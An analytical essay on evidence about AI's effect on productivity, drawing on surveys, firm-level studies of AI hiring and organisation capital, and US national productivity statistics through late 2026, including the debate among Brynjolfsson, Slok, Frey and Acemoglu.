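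Some large firms have moved beyond chatbots to agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey, reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey advises companies on AI, so its respondents may be keener on the technology than most.

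About a third of respondents to the same survey worked for organisations that had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI. Suppose a firm stops paying $200,000 a year for a program and its existing staff build a replacement in their spare hours. Its value added rises by $200,000 a year because it buys less from other firms, but its sales per worker do not change. *Firm Data on AI* asked about sales per employee, so its figures would miss such a gain.

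### What company accounts add

The most favourable estimate for the period comes from Europe. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) matched a survey to the accounts of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, and estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. They found no sign that adopters cut jobs in the short run.

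To reduce selection bias, the economists used the AI adoption rate of similar American firms as an instrumental variable for each European firm's adoption. They reasoned that American adoption reflects what the technology can do for that kind of business, not the circumstances of one European firm. But the same kinds of firm may be becoming more productive on both continents for other reasons. If large information companies adopt AI quickly in America and are also becoming more productive everywhere for those other reasons, the method will count the whole improvement as an effect of AI.

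Gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms, and Aldasoro and colleagues found that firms needed to invest in software and data or in training to get the full benefit. This supports the case for complementary investment, although firms that spend on training may also be better managed. The 4% estimate covers all kinds of AI and does not separate out the contribution of generative AI.

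The European estimate of 4% is hard to reconcile with what executives reported. If only the 69% of firms that used AI gained anything, the average gain of 0.29% becomes about 0.4% per firm using AI, a tenth of the European figure. The instrument may have exaggerated the European effect. Self-reports can overstate gains, but executives may also have missed some, for instance when a better product sold well and nobody traced the sales to AI.

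According to Peck, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at the large American companies in the S&P 500, excluding the seven biggest technology firms. Slok concluded that AI had brought these companies no financial payoff. His figures do not compare firms that used AI heavily with firms that did not, so they cannot show how these companies would have performed without AI.

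Company accounts are better than surveys at detecting large effects but worse at detecting small ones. Babina and colleagues' estimate for sales per worker had a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points, so a gain of 0.6% would be too small to detect in such data. If AI had made most companies 15% more productive overall, the same gain as for the support agents, their accounts would very probably show it.

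Records of actual use, matched to company accounts, would be more informative than either source alone. Chatterji and colleagues have begun to do this by linking ChatGPT Enterprise use to the accounts of American listed companies, but so far they have described which companies adopted it, not how their productivity changed. Adopters were larger and more valuable than other companies, and spent more on R&D and administration relative to their size, so a simple comparison of the two groups' productivity would suffer from selection bias.

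## AI hiring from 2018 to 2024: the study that found productivity gains

Using data that ended in 2018, Babina and colleagues found that firms that hired AI specialists grew without becoming more productive. Two of those four researchers, Tania Babina and Alex He, returned to the question with Renhao Jiang, using data up to 2024. In August 2026 they reported that firms that built up their AI staff in recent years did become more productive. They trace the gains to organisation capital that AI workers helped to create.

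### Six more years of data

The new measure again counts staff with AI skills, but its list of skills now runs from machine learning through generative AI to agents. A list drawn up in 2018 would miss an engineer who connects a language model to a company's records, and so would undercount AI staff at the most up-to-date firms. Babina describes the data as covering 15 years of AI-skilled employment at American public companies. The new list alone cannot explain the result, because the same measure shows no link with productivity growth over the previous decade.

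Long (2026) gives the main estimates in *Fact of the Week*, a note for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. In firms whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more, sales per worker grew 6.2 percentage points more over six years, and total factor productivity grew 7.5 points more. Suppose two retailers each sold $300,000 per worker in 2018, and the share of AI workers then grew by one standard deviation more at one than at the other. If sales per worker grew by 10% at the retailer with slower AI hiring, to $330,000 in 2024, the estimate implies growth of 16.2% at the other, to $348,600.

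The table compares these estimates with those of the earlier study. Each estimate is the extra growth associated with one standard deviation more AI hiring.

| | 2010–2018, total | 2010–2018, per year | 2018–2024, total | 2018–2024, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per worker, points | 1.3 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| TFP, points | −0.3 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 1.3 |

According to Babina, the gains build over several years. If they built evenly, a firm would be about 1% ahead after one year. Company accounts are too noisy to show a difference that small, so a board that judged its new AI team after 12 months would probably conclude that the team had achieved nothing.

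This result conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that nine in ten executives reported no effect. Most listed firms hired few AI specialists in the earlier period. Suppose one firm in ten increased its AI staff by one standard deviation and gained 6.2%, while the others added no AI staff and gained nothing. The average gain would be 0.62% over six years, or 0.31% over three, close to the 0.29% that the executives reported. The one-in-ten share is an assumption, but the example shows that the average gain can be small even when a few firms gain a lot.

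The two estimates also suggest that the gain did not come from buying unusual amounts of equipment. In a Cobb-Douglas function, growth in output per worker equals TFP growth plus capital's weight times growth in capital per worker. With a weight of 0.3, the estimates of 6.2 for sales per worker and 7.5 for TFP imply that capital per worker grew about four points less at the firms that hired more AI staff. The difference between the estimates is small enough to be chance, however, so capital per worker may not have grown more slowly at these firms.

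### Whether the two periods really differ

An estimate that is significant in one period and insignificant in another does not prove that the effect changed. The 95% intervals for 2010 to 2018 reached 5.6% for sales per worker and 7.0% for TFP, only just below the new estimates. A proper test divides the difference between the two estimates by its own uncertainty:

z = (β_late − β_early) / √(SE_late² + SE_early²)

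Here β is the estimated gain per year and SE is its standard error. The difference is significant at the usual level if z is above 1.96. The later gain in sales per worker is about 0.87 points a year higher than the earlier one, whose standard error was about 0.28 points a year. For this difference to be significant, the new six-year estimate of 6.2 would need a standard error below about 2.1 points, a third of its size. For TFP, the new estimate would have to be about 2.7 times its standard error. If a new estimate were only just significant, at about twice its standard error, the gain could still have been the same in both periods.

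A standard deviation can also represent a different number of specialists in each period. Suppose it was 60 specialists per 10,000 workers before 2018 and 120 afterwards. A gain of 6.2 points for 120 specialists is 3.1 points for 60, well inside the earlier interval. In that case, each specialist may have added as much to productivity before 2018 as later, and the earlier study may have had too few specialists to detect the gain.

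Some research also finds gains before 2018. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) studied about 2,600 innovative listed American companies from 2011 to 2021 and report that those that adopted AI raised their productivity and market value. The adopters spent more on R&D but no more on equipment, and their operating costs did not change significantly. Innovative firms may therefore have gained earlier than the average firm.

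Their estimate for the whole economy is harder to accept. They calculate that adopters raised national TFP by about 1.51% in a typical year after adoption. They also cite a much smaller estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who added up the savings on individual tasks and got 0.064 percentage points a year, or 0.64 points over ten years. Some of the adopters' gains may have come from whatever made them innovative rather than from AI.

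Productivity rose faster at firms that built up their AI staff after 2018. The claim that this was not true before 2018 is weaker, and 2018 may only be when researchers first had enough AI workers to count.

### Do thriving firms simply hire more AI staff?

Higher productivity could also lead to AI hiring, since a firm that is doing well has money for specialists. Long reports that the result holds with other measures of AI and of productivity, and that earlier productivity trends, acquisitions, offshoring, the pandemic and shocks to particular industries do not explain it.

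The check on offshoring matters because cutting other jobs raises both the AI share of a company's workforce and its sales per worker. Suppose a company with $3 billion in sales and 10,000 workers, 100 of them in AI, moves 1,000 call centre jobs to a foreign supplier. Its AI share rises from 1% to 1.11% and its sales per worker from $300,000 to $333,000, without any improvement from AI. Layoffs at home, or a switch to domestic contractors, would have the same effect. The distortion is probably modest, because hiring 60 more AI specialists would have raised the AI share about five times as much.

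The check on earlier trends rules out the explanation that productivity was already growing faster at these firms before they hired AI staff, but other changes that began at the same time as the hiring could still explain the gains.

Price increases may also explain the gain in sales per worker, since a company that raises prices more than its rivals looks more productive. American consumer prices rose by about 25% from 2018 to 2024, compared with 15% from 2010 to 2018. If firms with growing AI staffs had raised prices by six points more than their competitors, this would account for almost all of the gain. Comparing firms within the same industry would not remove the error. There is no evidence that these firms raised prices more, but firms with market power had more room to do so in the later period.

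The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. If one standard deviation again meant 60 specialists, 6.2% of $3 billion in sales would be $186 million a year, or $3.1 million per specialist. If it meant 200 specialists, it would still be $930,000 each. Few employees add that much through their own work, so the estimate must also reflect complementary investments and perhaps advantages unrelated to AI.

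*Pay and Beyond* (2025) cites a similar finding by Jensen and Schneider that firms asking for more digital skills in their job advertisements were more productive, especially when the skills were in data science and AI. Total employment at these firms then grew. But firms that are already productive may simply advertise for better-qualified people.

### Reading organisation capital from job descriptions

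Babina, He and Jiang define organisation capital as lasting knowledge that a firm gains through its work and that makes production more efficient. Other economists have inferred it from administrative spending, share prices or surveys of management. The new study instead uses workers' job descriptions to identify the jobs that build it. For example, an insurance employee builds organisation capital by turning the underwriters' rules of thumb into a shared pricing system, but not by producing a monthly sales chart.

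By this measure, 58% of AI jobs build organisation capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. Among AI jobs, the share rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two-thirds in 2024, while among other jobs it stayed at around one-third. The productivity gains came from the AI jobs that build organisation capital.

This is the most direct answer so far to why hiring specialists may not raise productivity. Two firms might each hire 20 AI specialists. In one, the specialists build a forecasting system that records what the buyers know about each supplier, and the purchasing department uses it every day. In the other, they answer one-off questions from executives. Both firms show the same rise in AI staff, but only the first would keep what its specialists had made if they left. On average in the data, about 12 of every 20 AI specialists do the first kind of work.

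It also suggests why productivity rose this time, while firms in the earlier study grew without becoming more productive. Unlike a new product, a system that makes existing work more efficient raises output without a matching rise in staff. The earlier study found no sign of such improvements in process patents, but firms seldom patent the way they plan deliveries or check invoices.

Part of the gap between 58% and 31% could reflect word choice, because AI engineers habitually write that they "built" or "deployed" something. The most capable engineers may also get the AI jobs that build organisation capital, in which case the gains would reflect talent as much as the type of work.

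Causation may also run the other way, from organisation capital to AI. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, found that British firms adopted AI more often if they were well managed, and also if they let lower levels of the organisation develop products. This suggests that firms that already work systematically hire AI specialists partly because they can use them.

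One of Babina's findings makes it less likely that AI staff merely mark out well-organised companies. The gains were especially strong at firms that began with less organisation capital, whereas that explanation predicts that the best-organised firms would gain most. A plausible reason is that a firm with little knowledge written down has more left to record. The factory evidence fits this, since young manufacturers gained from AI while old plants with established routines lost. But firms that lack good systems and still hire AI specialists may be unusually determined to change, and might have improved without the specialists.

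### Better technology or accumulated know-how

If the effect did grow after 2018, either the technology had improved or firms had learned to use it. The changing mix of AI jobs explains only a small part of the growth. A firm with 60 specialists would have had about 30 jobs that build organisation capital with the 2010 mix and about 40 with the 2024 mix. If each of those jobs had the same effect in both periods and other AI jobs had none, the earlier gain should have been about three-quarters of the later one, or more than 4.5 points over six years. The earlier study found 1.3 points over eight. Either each of these jobs became more valuable or the earlier study missed a gain.

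Most firms could not use generative AI before the end of 2022, so it could have contributed to the gains only in the last two of the six years. If gains take several years to build, much of the improvement by 2024 probably came from systems that firms had started earlier with older machine learning. Those older tools were also improving, so better technology could have contributed even without generative AI.

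A field experiment gives cleaner evidence that know-how matters. *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) followed 515 fast-growing start-ups. The researchers told some of them how other companies had reorganised work around AI, which prompted them to look for uses in more parts of the business. These firms found 44% more uses than the rest, many in product development. All the start-ups could buy the same AI, so the difference came from knowing where to apply it. But a firm can find a use for AI without earning money from it, and the result may not apply to established firms, which have more routines to undo.

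The experiment shows that know-how limits what firms get from AI at a given level of technology, but not that know-how improved after 2018. The effects of better know-how and better tools are hard to separate with annual accounts because better tools reached all firms at about the same time. Firms that hired many AI specialists before 2018 and few afterwards would be the most informative. If their productivity also rose later, the gains came from systems they had already built. If only recent hiring brought gains, better technology would be the likelier cause.

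### What AI specialists bring from their last employer

Firms can also acquire know-how by hiring people who learned it elsewhere. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers moving among over 16,000 American companies. They estimated a Cobb-Douglas production function that included AI investment at the companies each firm had hired its AI staff from. Firms produced more when those previous employers had invested more in AI. Economists call this a productivity spillover because one company benefits from another's investment.

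Wang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Tambe and Hitt that firms also gained from hiring experienced IT workers from IT-intensive companies, by the equivalent of 20% to 30% of those companies' own return on IT. The spillovers from AI staff were two to three times as large as those from other IT staff, after adjusting for the number of workers.

Firms' productivity rose significantly when they hired AI workers from companies with few layers of management, and from companies that used the lean startup method, in which teams release a simple early version of a product, test it on customers and revise it. Hiring from other companies brought little gain. With traditional IT, spillovers came mainly from large companies with standard procedures, because a stock-control system, for example, works in much the same way everywhere.

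Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what people learn on the job. At Airbnb, for example, engineers who work on search and pricing run experiments every week with colleagues from other departments, and learn how customers react and why models fail in practice. An engineer who only adjusts one model in a large hierarchy may know as much mathematics but has learned less about what makes AI useful. Their tests supported this explanation, showing that flat, lean companies produced more AI generalists.

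This result can fit with the idea that organisation capital belongs to a single firm, although the two seem at odds. People who change jobs leave the old company's data and systems behind. They take their experience of building such systems, but the new employer can use that experience only by letting them build such systems again.

Selection bias is again a risk, because engineers from admired companies may choose to join firms that are already thriving. Wang and colleagues addressed this with instrumental variables, including differences between states in how strictly courts enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining rivals. But these laws affect the movement of all kinds of staff, so they could change a firm's productivity without involving AI workers. If the benefit depends on where specialists come from, the average of zero in the earlier decade could hide gains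 at firms that hired from the right places.

Hiring of AI workers has become more concentrated. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, mapped moves by AI workers in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. Among firms that hired any AI workers from other firms, the top tenth received 55.8% of them in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Hiring of other workers was even more concentrated, but the top tenth's share barely changed from about 83%.

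In an average year, about 27% of the most central American firms in the AI network dropped out of that group, compared with fewer than 10% in the network for other workers. So a company can lose its position in AI hiring quickly, and an outsider has some chance of taking it.

Li and colleagues measured a firm's position with PageRank, which here gives a firm a high score if it attracts AI staff from firms that themselves attract AI staff. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 2.3% higher enterprise value (roughly, the value of a company's shares plus its net debt) the following year, with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 3.7%. The comparison followed 3,329 firms over time and accounted for the size of each firm's AI workforce.

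The researchers also examined earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, but their conclusions mainly concern enterprise value, which is a weak guide to productivity, as Rock found with TensorFlow. AI specialists may also prefer to join companies that investors already expect to do well.

### Listed companies and the rest

Most businesses are not listed and employ no AI specialists, so the gains at public companies may not apply to them. AI use rises steadily with firm size. Coyle and colleagues report that 44.4% of British firms with at least 250 staff had adopted AI by 2025, compared with 24.3% of those with fewer than ten. These figures include firms that only rent their AI, which a count of AI staff would leave out. Baslandze and colleagues found that the typical American firm only rents its AI.

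It is unclear whether renting AI can also build organisation capital. A shop that pays for a chatbot may write down its procedures for the first time to give them to the software, and competitors that buy the same chatbot do not get those procedures. The start-ups in the experiment found new uses for AI after receiving only information, so a firm may not need a large technical team to begin.

The estimates for listed companies are also hard to apply to small ones. If one standard deviation is 60 specialists per 10,000 workers, then for a firm with 118 employees, the median in the survey of finance chiefs, it is about 0.7 of a specialist. If the firm hired one, that person would have to clean the data, build the system and persuade everyone else to use it, which a team does at a large company.

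## National productivity figures, 2023 to 2026

If the gains at firms with AI staff are real and spreading, national productivity should eventually rise. American output per hour has grown faster since 2023 than it did in the 2010s, but as of December 2026 the national figures do not show that AI is the cause. Most of the extra growth came from additional equipment and from firms running their staff and machines harder. Total factor productivity has improved only a little.

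### The latest figures

Output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the fastest growth since the third quarter of 2020. Output rose at a 4.9% rate while hours did not change. Because these are annual rates, the actual gain over the three months was about 1.2%. Quarterly rates swing widely (the second quarter's was 2.1%), so growth over a full year, which was 2.4%, is a better guide.

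Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Manufacturing did not contribute to this recovery. Its productivity has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019 and fell by 0.1% over the latest year.

The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series gives a much weaker picture. It adjusts TFP for utilisation, meaning how hard firms run their people and machines. If a courier company's drivers hurry and deliver 220 parcels in a shift instead of 200, output per hour rises by 10%, but the company has no better technology and will lose the gain when the drivers slow down. The bank's August update covers the year to mid-2026:

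| Growth in the business sector, annual rate, % | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 4.55 | 2.33 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 2.0 |
| TFP | 3.52 | 1.02 | 0.18 | −0.34 | 1.1 |
| Utilisation | 1.16 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 1.85 | 1.5 |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation | 2.35 | 0.30 | −2.13 | −2.19 | −0.4 |

Output per hour grew by about 2.0%. More intensive use of staff and machines contributed 1.5 points, and more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce contributed another 0.9, which leaves adjusted TFP growth at −0.4%. Firms' technology is unlikely to have deteriorated at a 2% annual rate in early 2026, so the quarterly figures probably contain a lot of error. The bank has to estimate effort because nobody records it directly.

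Li (2026) calculates in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* that output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, up from 1.5% between 2005 and 2022. Adjusted total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 0.7% a year, up from 0.5%, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the increase in output-per-hour growth. During the computer boom of 1996 to 2004, adjusted TFP grew by about 2% a year.

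AI could still have caused part of the rest, because data centres and software give each worker more capital, as the automatic ovens did for the bakery.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy had entered a sustained period of fast productivity growth. For the end of 2025, the probability was 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on total factor productivity (TFP). When the economists gave the model only data up to 1997, early in the computer boom, output per hour again gave the more optimistic signal. They take this as grounds for cautious optimism, but it is a single precedent, chosen because a boom followed.

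### Brynjolfsson, Slok and Frey

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the AI productivity take-off was finally visible. According to Fortune (2026), he noted that the government had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy seemed to be growing at 3.7% in the fourth quarter. If fewer people than first estimated had produced the same output, productivity must have been higher. Brynjolfsson estimated that it rose by 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. In his view the United States was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve, when firms build assets that the accounts omit, and entering a "harvest phase", when those assets raise measured output.

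The official figures broadly support his estimate. According to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, the bureau put growth at 2.8% from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, but at 2.2% when it compared the averages of the two years. The cut to the job figures explains only about 0.25 of the 1.3 points by which growth exceeded its earlier average, because the 403,000 jobs removed were about 0.25% of the roughly 160 million on American payrolls. Growth has not accelerated since then.

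TFP is a bigger problem for the harvest claim. It should rise during a harvest, but adjusted TFP fell in the year to mid-2026. Low TFP is compatible with the J-curve only if firms are still building, the phase Brynjolfsson thought was ending. His co-author Syverson, in a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, writes that it is too early to say where AI is on the curve. Syverson also notes that faster growth began in mid-2022, when AI investment was still small, and that business formation and job changes picked up around the same time.

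Imas reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that Jason Furman, previously a sceptic, came to agree with Brynjolfsson in March 2026, after the data revisions and the growing number of company studies. Brynjolfsson advised some caution because productivity figures are volatile.

He has also bet that productivity growth will average 1.8% over the 2020s, according to geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here*. Growth has averaged 2.3% for nearly seven years, so an average of roughly 0.8% for the rest of the decade would be enough for him to win. Winning would be weak evidence of AI's effect, since much of the growth came before firms used it widely.

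Torsten Slok, the economist who found flat profit margins at large companies outside the technology giants, disputed Brynjolfsson's view that the gains were already visible. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*, quotes him as saying that AI is "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", including the figures for jobs and inflation. Slok did not rule out a J-curve, but he argued that fierce competition was pushing down the price of AI tools, so the gains would depend on how other industries used the tools rather than on the companies selling them.

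Some of Slok's evidence has since weakened. Profits per unit of output at American non-financial companies rose by 18.7% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and hours worked in business barely grew while output rose by 2.6%. Neither change can clearly be attributed to AI. The profit figure includes the big technology companies and may reflect higher prices, since inflation was 3.7% in July. Li finds that the supply of workers slowed along with demand for them, which would hold down hours however firms used AI.

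Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, expects the gains to stay small. He cites the San Francisco Fed's adjusted series, which then showed growth of 0.2% over the year (he calls it labour productivity, but the series measures TFP). His main argument is that AI, unlike a spreadsheet, can produce a plausible document that is wrong, so someone with expertise has to check it. He calls this the "verification tax". A lawyer who saves three hours drafting a motion but spends two checking it has a net gain of one hour. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing fabricated citations, which the opposing lawyers found.

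On this view, AI should help most where errors do little harm and are easy to spot, as in customer support. Mistakes by AI agents that move money or change code would do more harm, and firms that hire fewer junior staff would eventually have fewer people able to check the work. Frey thinks that audit trails, professional standards and insurance rules will take longer to develop than new models.

The argument is persuasive for law and medicine, but it does not establish how much productivity is lost to checking AI's work across the economy. His evidence that checking can cancel the whole gain is the METR trial, which used tools from early 2025. Weak TFP does not show the size of this loss, because time spent building unrecorded assets would also lower TFP.

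### Industries that use more AI

*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, a St. Louis Fed study by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), compares recent productivity growth with the trend before the pandemic. Output per hour grew by 2.16% a year from the end of 2022 to mid-2025, against 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019. Over two and a half years the difference adds up to about 1.9%. This figure includes extra growth from all causes, not only AI, and 2015 to 2019 was a period of slow growth. Growth since 2022 has not exceeded the post-war average of 2.2% a year.

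Comparing industries should be more informative, because a general improvement in the economy would not favour industries that use AI. According to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, the St. Louis Fed economists found that industries reporting one percentage point more time saved through generative AI had grown 2.7 points faster relative to their earlier trend. The correlation was 0.32, so time savings accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Saving 1% of working time should raise output by about 1%, so the 2.7-point association suggests that these industries also differed in other ways. The economists did not claim that AI caused the difference.

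Economists at the Kansas City Fed also found that productivity grew faster from late 2023 to mid-2025 in industries where more firms used AI. Their estimate implies that productivity in an industry where 30% of firms use AI grew four percentage points a year faster than in one where 10% do. AI is very unlikely to account for the whole difference, because if each additional firm using AI became 4% more productive, the European estimate for adopters, the industry's productivity would rise by only 0.8% in total. Information and professional services, which use a lot of AI, were already among the largest contributors to productivity growth before the pandemic.

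The evidence that industries using more AI account for the national productivity pickup is weak. In the Kansas City data, AI use explained less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information industry's, although manufacturers use less AI. The gains were also narrow, since the lowest-contributing industries, which make up 64% of the economy, added nothing on net.

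Syverson ran a similar test with data to 2025 and found a positive relation between AI use and productivity acceleration across industries, but it could be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with a large acceleration despite using little AI. Excluding retail more than doubled the strength of the relation, but Syverson warns against simply dropping an inconvenient industry. Li found that professional services contributed more to productivity growth than before the pandemic, while information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, did not.

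### Acemoglu's forecast

Daron Acemoglu's forecast, which Acharya and colleagues cite as a TFP gain of 0.64% over ten years and Rogelberg as 0.5%, dates from 2024. Acemoglu multiplied two numbers:

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI cut the cost of the affected tasks by 15%, for example, a gain of 0.64% would mean it affected only about 4% of the economy's work. Acemoglu told an interviewer, "I don't think we should belittle 0.5% in 10 years", but called it disappointing compared with what the industry has promised.

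AI has improved much faster since then, and agents now do programming tasks that people recently did by hand. Use has also spread. In Bick and colleagues' survey, at least a fifth of workers used AI on more than 40% of their job tasks. That implies some AI use in at least 8% of worker-task combinations, at least twice the 4% in the example. But at least half of workers used it on fewer than 3% of their tasks, and someone who asks a chatbot one question a week saves far less than 15%.

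The productivity data allow a rough check of Acemoglu's forecast. Adjusted TFP has grown about 0.2 points a year faster since early 2023 than it did from 2005 to 2022. Over three and a quarter years that comes to 0.65 points, about as much as he expected AI to add in ten. His forecast was far too low if AI caused all of that gain, but it may still be roughly right if AI caused a tenth of it. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, cited by Imas, put AI's contribution to TFP growth in 2025 at only 0.01 points.

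The formula also counts only savings on existing work. It leaves out innovation and extra demand, to which *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) mainly attributes the gains at American firms. Acemoglu's forecast is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though no national figure has yet refuted it.

### Why gains at firms may not add up

AI may only move sales from one firm to another, as Brynjolfsson thought computers might. Suppose two insurers each sell $100 million of policies with 200 staff, and one uses AI to win $6 million of sales from the other. Sales per worker rise by 6% at the AI user and fall by 6% at its rival, but total sales do not change. A study comparing the two would find the AI user nearly 13% more productive. The link between AI hiring and productivity from 2018 to 2024 comes from comparing firms, so it may partly reflect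 sales taken from rivals. Sales that move between firms in the same industry don't affect the industry's total, which is one reason to take the weak industry results seriously.

Real gains also raise the national average less if few firms make them. If the listed firms that built up their AI staff produced a fifth of national output, their extra growth of about one percentage point a year would add about 0.2 points to national growth.

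Ordinary revisions to the data are larger than that. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that the bureau first estimated third-quarter growth in 2026 at 3.6%, then raised it to 4.9% after the government revised GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. The estimate of growth over the year rose from 2.1% to 2.4%. Revisions can also lower the figures. The bureau first estimated growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, but by May 2026 Frey was citing 1.8%.

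The lower job figures behind Brynjolfsson's argument may also understate employment. Each year the government corrects its payroll survey using unemployment insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) points out that employers leave unauthorised immigrants out of these records, though many include them in the headcounts they give the survey. If the number of workers left out this way grew in 2024 and 2025, the correction removed people who were still working, and part of the measured productivity gain came from uncounted hours.
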